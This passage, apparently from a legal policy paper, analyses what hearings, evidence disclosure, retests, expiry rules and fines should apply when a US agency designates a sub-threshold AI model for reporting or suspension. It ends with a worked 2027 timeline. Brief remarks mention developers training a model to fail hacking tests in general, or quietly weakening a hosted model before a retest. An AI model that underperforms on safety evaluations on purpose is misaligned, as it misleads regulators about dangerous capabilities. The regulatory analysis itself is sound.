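Here Δp is the reduction in the chance of a wrong decision, L is what a wrong decision costs the developer, C is the cost of the safeguard, and D is the harm from waiting for it. Judges don't calculate this, but made-up numbers show how much the stakes matter. Suppose a hearing would cut the chance of error from 15% to 10%. If a wrong designation costs the developer $100,000 in reports it shouldn't have had to write, the hearing is worth $5,000, which wouldn't pay for a lawyer's preparation. If a model that earns $1 million a day is wrongly suspended for 45 days, the same hearing is worth $2.25 million.

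The Supreme Court drew a similar distinction between two benefits. In 1970, *Goldberg v. Kelly* required a hearing with evidence before a state cut off someone's welfare. In *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the Court voted 6–2 not to require such a hearing before the government stopped disability payments. Welfare recipients had nothing else to live on, while disability payments didn't depend on need. Decisions to stop them also usually relied on doctors' written reports. Eldridge could answer the agency's reasons in writing, and he could still get a full hearing and back pay later.

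Test scores, like doctors' reports, come from specialists, and nobody has to judge whether a witness is lying. A developer facing only reporting duties therefore has a weak case for a trial if it can see the scores and respond to them before the duties start. Waiting a few weeks for that response does the public little harm.

Delay matters much more under a power to suspend than under a reporting law. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders are one such power, and the Homeland Security shutdown power in the bill described in Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) is another. The developer could lose much more from a mistake, and so could the public if a dangerous model stays in use for another month. The FRONTIER Act therefore lets the Secretary act before the hearing when the danger is too close to wait, an exception a reporting law doesn't need.

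Mashaw, in *The Supreme Court's Due Process Calculus for Administrative Adjudication*, criticized the *Mathews* test for focusing on technique and neglecting the values that due process serves. His criticism has some force here, because a developer that would have lost anyway still has reason to want to know why the government singled it out. After the Anthropic dispute, other companies would want to know too. These interests justify a few pages of explanation even when the explanation wouldn't change the result.

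### Criteria that developers can read in advance

Congress could write a test score into the statute, leave the standard to officials, or set the standard itself and have the agency publish the tests. A score in the statute would go out of date within months. Leaving the standard to officials would repeat the uncertainty that developers complained about in SB 1047's performance clause. *Legal Considerations* suggests that specific, objective capability criteria might suit a regulation better than a statute, especially if officials have to update them often. That favors having Congress set the standard and the agency publish the tests.

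A useful list would name each test, the number of attempts, the tools the model may use, the computing power allowed per answer and the comparison model. It should also set a margin. CAISI's two ExploitBench scores for GLM-5.2 differed by 2.6 points, so a margin of at least five points would keep the agency from designating a model because of noise.

The agency can publish all this while keeping the test questions private, although some developers might still train a model to fail hacking tests in general. If the agency changed its tests, it would have to say so and explain why, as MetLife's case showed.

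### Notice and evidence

*Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014) shows why an open-ended invitation to submit evidence is a poor substitute for notice. Ralls, a company owned by two Chinese nationals, had bought four wind farm projects in Oregon near a Navy training area. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies, reviewed the purchase, and President Obama then ordered Ralls to sell the projects on national security grounds. The D.C. Circuit ruled that the government owed Ralls notice of the action, access to the evidence and a chance to rebut it, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs (2014). Ralls had already submitted documents and dealt with the committee, but the court said this wasn't enough because the company couldn't "tailor its submission" to concerns it hadn't heard.

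A notice of designation could give only the conclusion, as the Defense Department's letter to Anthropic did, summarize the evidence, as the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau does, or include the evidence itself. Including the evidence is best for test results because a summary of them is hard to answer. A developer told only that its model scored 61% on a cyber suite cannot check that result. It needs the score on each task, the settings, the grading rules and the logs of what its model did, all of which the agency already has. According to an article on Mondaq, after *Ralls* the government handed over a large amount of unclassified evidence and claimed privilege over parts of only two documents. This is only one case, but it suggests that agencies can disclose much more than they volunteer.

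The comparison model's results are harder to disclose. CAISI tests American closed models with safeguards switched off, and OpenAI may not want a competitor to read which attacks its unprotected model can carry out. But without those results, a developer can't check a claim that its model matches OpenAI's. The agency could show them only to outside lawyers and experts who promise confidentiality, or it could choose comparison models whose detailed results are already public. The second approach is simpler, and more models will qualify as older covered models age.

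### Rerunning the tests

A developer should be able to ask for a retest, particularly when the first result depends on a few successes. Kimi K3 finished the simulated network attack once in ten tries, so its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3% to 45%. Ten successes in 100 tries would narrow the range to about 5–18%. AISI estimates that a full run with V4 Pro costs $1.19, so 90 more tries at that price would cost just over $100.

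The agency could answer a challenge by describing its method, letting the developer run the tests, or rerunning them with new tasks of the same kind. Describing the method won't reveal a grading error. Giving the developer the tasks would spoil them for testing later models, and for some weapons questions it would be dangerous. Rerunning the tests with new tasks avoids both problems. It also answers the complaint that a model had seen the questions in training, which is the objection DeepSeek or Z.ai would be most likely to raise.

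The developer's staff could watch the second run on the agency's premises. The FRONTIER Act lets large developers impose security rules on their outside auditors, including limits on note-taking and copying, and an agency could apply the same rules to visiting engineers. For a closed model, the agency should keep a record of the version it first tested, because the developer could quietly weaken the hosted model before the second run.

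Asking for a rerun is risky for the developer, because the model could score higher the second time with the developer's help.

### Rebuttal and the hearing

The arguments open to a developer depend on the legal standard for designation. If the standard is capability, the developer can argue that the scores are wrong, that the agency chose the wrong comparison model or that it tested a different version, but it can't use its safeguards as a defense. The best candidate for an exception is a closed model that the developer has withdrawn and no longer uses. Google made a similar argument about its discontinued payment service. A developer that has published the model's weights can't make that argument.

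The hearing could be a written exchange, with or without a call, or a trial with witnesses and cross-examination. Cross-examination is most useful when people disagree about what someone saw or intended. A dispute over test scores is mostly about documents, though engineers on both sides can often find the cause of a strange result faster by talking than by exchanging letters. So a written answer followed by one recorded technical call would be enough for a reporting duty. It would probably also satisfy *Londoner*, since the developer could offer both argument and proof.

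### Who decides, and with what reasons

Since 1975 the Supreme Court has allowed the same agency to investigate a case and decide it, so CAISI could constitutionally test a model, recommend its designation and sign the order. Congress should still separate these roles. CAISI would run the tests and write the notice, and the decision would go to a Commerce official who had no part in either and isn't negotiating with the developer. This would prevent a repeat of Emil Michael's double role in the Anthropic case.

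Congress could add outside advisers, like the EU's scientific panel. They would make the decision more credible, especially to a foreign developer that suspects a political motive, but experts in this field often work for or consult with the covered companies. Congress could reasonably require consultation only when the developer disputes the test method, and give the advisers a week. A commission with several members would be slower and could let a few members keep an old designation in place, as the Council's two-thirds vote does.

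The official's written reasons should give the scores, explain why the comparison is fair and answer each of the developer's main objections. Doing so also protects the agency, because a court will uphold an order only for the reasons the agency gave when it acted. Three pages might be enough when the developer hasn't contested the scores. The agency should publish the reasons with sensitive details removed and, as the FRONTIER Act requires for final suspension orders, describe what it removed and why.

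### Trade secrets and classified evidence

The evidence for designating a sub-threshold model will usually be unclassified, like the scores CAISI already publishes. The exceptions would be tests of knowledge about nuclear weapons, where the questions may be secret, and intelligence about how a foreign laboratory trained its model.

Courts have dealt with secret evidence in cases about foreign groups that the State Department labels terrorist organizations. Midpage's *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2014) lists two that the *Ralls* court drew on. In 2001 the D.C. Circuit required the State Department to give the National Council of Resistance of Iran notice and access to the unclassified evidence. In 2010 it ruled for the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran because the department had shown the group the unclassified material only after deciding to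 keep it on the list. Neither group could demand the classified files. The *Ralls* court also distinguished between classified and unclassified evidence, and JD Supra quotes its finding that "a substantial interest in national security" justified withholding classified information.

Giving a developer the unclassified evidence may not help it much if officials can also rely on evidence it never sees. In 2012 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, went further in a case about an Islamic charity in Oregon, holding that the Treasury should have given the charity an unclassified summary of the secret evidence or let a lawyer with a security clearance see it. A designation law should require such a summary, which for a weapons test could give the topic, the number of questions and the model's score. It should also forbid designations based only on classified evidence.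 The agency would lose little, because models that are dangerous in one classified field and ordinary in every other are rare, and suspending such a model would be a better remedy than requiring reports.

Protecting the developer's secrets is easier because Congress has examples to follow. The FRONTIER Act lets a developer remove trade secrets from its public reports, but the developer must explain each removal, keep the full text for at least five years and send the agency a complete copy. The same rule could cover whatever the developer submits in its defense. Otherwise, the developer might have to choose between revealing its training method and losing its case.

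### Whether reports are due during a challenge

The FRONTIER Act's reporting rules would work poorly for designated models. A developer must publish its transparency report before or at the same time as it releases a frontier model. A model below the compute threshold will usually be on the market already when the agency designates it, so its developer would already have missed the deadline. The law needs a separate deadline for designated models. The bill gives a developer that first becomes "large" 90 days to publish a risk framework, but a single transparency report could be ready in 30.

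While a developer challenges its designation in court, Congress could require full reporting, including a public version, pause reporting entirely, or require only confidential reports to the agency. A complete pause would give every developer a reason to sue, even with a hopeless case, because the delay alone is valuable. Publication could reveal trade secrets, and a later ruling for the developer couldn't make them secret again. Confidential reporting avoids both problems. The agency would learn about incidents and upcoming releases from the start, and the developer wouldn't have to publish anything until the court had decided whether to grant a stay, which is an order suspending the designation while the case continues.

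A stay would also matter less if filings were confidential, since judges normally grant one only if the developer is likely to win and would otherwise suffer harm that the court can't repair. The statute could send all cases to one court and give developers 30 days to sue. It should also say that judges should usually leave a designation that imposes a reporting duty in place while the agency corrects a procedural mistake, as the D.C. Circuit did in *Hesai*, unless there is serious doubt about the scores.

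### Expiry and release

A designation could last until the agency ends it, as in the EU. The agency could instead have to review it every year, as the Financial Stability Oversight Council does, or the designation could expire unless the agency renews it. Expiry suits models best because the agency must act to keep a designation in force. Agencies neglect reviews, and under the annual review option an old designation would stay in force when they did. With a 12-month term, the agency would have to retest the model against current ones before renewing. That period also fits the Frontier Model Forum's 12-month test.

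A fair objection to this is that a model doesn't become less dangerous when better ones appear, and that a designated model's duties would end sooner than those of a weaker covered model like Grok 3. Congress could reduce the difference by keeping the duty to report serious incidents after the other duties expire, since it requires no work until an incident occurs.

Developers should also be able to ask for earlier release from designation, and there should be a consequence if the agency misses its deadline to answer. The law on terrorist organizations gave the Secretary of State 180 days to decide a request to come off the list. In the People's Mojahedin case, the Secretary still hadn't decided some 600 days after the D.C. Circuit sent the case back, and in 2012 the court ordered a decision within four months. A designation law could give the agency 30 days to answer and let the designation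 lapse if it doesn't. To prevent a stream of requests, the law could copy the FRONTIER Act, which lets the Secretary quickly reject a repeat request that contains nothing substantially new.

### Fines and the right to a jury

In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission can't impose fines for fraud through in-house judges, because the Seventh Amendment guarantees a jury in such cases. A designation isn't a fine, so the ruling shouldn't prevent an agency from designating a model without a jury. The ruling would matter, though, if a designated developer refused to report.

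The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains how the Supreme Court limited *Jarkesy* in June 2026. The Federal Communications Commission had ordered four phone companies to pay a total of about $196 million over their handling of customers' location data. The Court upheld the procedure 8–1 because the orders are not binding until the Justice Department proves the case from the beginning in a trial with a right to a jury. No interest accrues in the meantime, and the commission can't hold an unpaid order against a company in other proceedings.

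The FRONTIER Act avoids the problem by requiring the Attorney General or a state attorney general to sue for any fine over a reporting violation. The AI Incident Reporting Act is more exposed because the Secretary of Commerce would set the fine after a hearing, up to $2 million per violation per day, and the Attorney General would sue only if the developer didn't pay. This resembles the phone companies' case, but the bill doesn't promise a fresh trial on the facts. *Finding Jarkesy's Limit*, a post on the Notice & Comment blog, notes that the Court relied partly on an explicit right to a jury in the phone law.

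Commerce could still argue that it may penalize a developer without a jury trial. *Jarkesy* concerned fraud, a long-standing common-law claim, while failing to file a report about an AI model has no close historical equivalent. The Supreme Court has let agencies judge some purely statutory violations without a jury, but it warned in *Jarkesy* that courts must treat this exception with care. One sentence in the bill guaranteeing a new trial would settle the question. Commerce would then depend on the Justice Department to bring its cases, unless Congress let it sue on its own.

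The daily fine also affects whether developers dare to challenge a designation. Under Moran's bill, a company that waited 30 days for a court to rule could owe $60 million, although Commerce would have to consider its good faith. The statute should stop fines from accumulating while a court considers a prompt request for a stay, as long as the developer is filing in confidence.

### A worked example

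Suppose that on March 1, 2027, a company with no covered model releases a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, under a third of the American compute trigger. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, about eight months of progress would make up the difference. At Epoch AI's lower rate of 2.23-fold a year, it would take 18 months. A model this efficient is therefore quite plausible in 2027.

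CAISI tests the model for three weeks, about as long as it took with GLM-5.2, and finds that the model matches two covered models on private cyber tests. The table shows the case under two procedures, with days since release in brackets. The light procedure uses the choices described above. The heavy one uses the Council's longest ordinary deadlines and pauses the duties until a court rules. The timeline allows eight months for that ruling, as in ByteDance's fast-track case.

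| Step | Light procedure | Heavy procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Notice to the developer | March 22, 2027 (21) | March 22, 2027 (21) |
| Developer answers or asks for a hearing | April 5 (35) | April 21 (51) |
| Rerun and technical call, or formal hearing | April 12 (42) | May 21 (81) |
| Decision | April 19 (49) | July 20 (141) |
| Last day to sue | May 19 (79) | August 19 (171) |
| Court rules | No effect on confidential reports unless it grants a stay | April 19, 2028 (415) |
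| First report due | May 19, 2027 (79) | May 19, 2028 (445) |

Under the light procedure, the developer says its model had seen some of the tasks in training. CAISI runs 70 new tasks. The score falls by two points but stays above the published margin, and the official signs the order a week later.

AISI estimates that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months on cyber, which gives a rough idea of how long such a skill stays unusual. Counting from the release, that period would end between July 1 and October 1, 2027. Under the light procedure, the agency decides 73 days before July 1. Under the heavy one, it decides 19 days after July 1 and 73 days before October 1, and the first report arrives more than seven months after October 1. By coincidence, the court rules in the heavy case on the day the light designation would expire.

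Most of the heavy procedure's delay comes from pausing the developer's duties during a lawsuit. If the developer had to report within 30 days of the heavy procedure's decision, the first report would arrive on August 19, 2027, 92 days later than in the light procedure. The pause adds another 274 days. A legislature can therefore give developers a fuller hearing with much less delay than if it also suspended the reports during a lawsuit.
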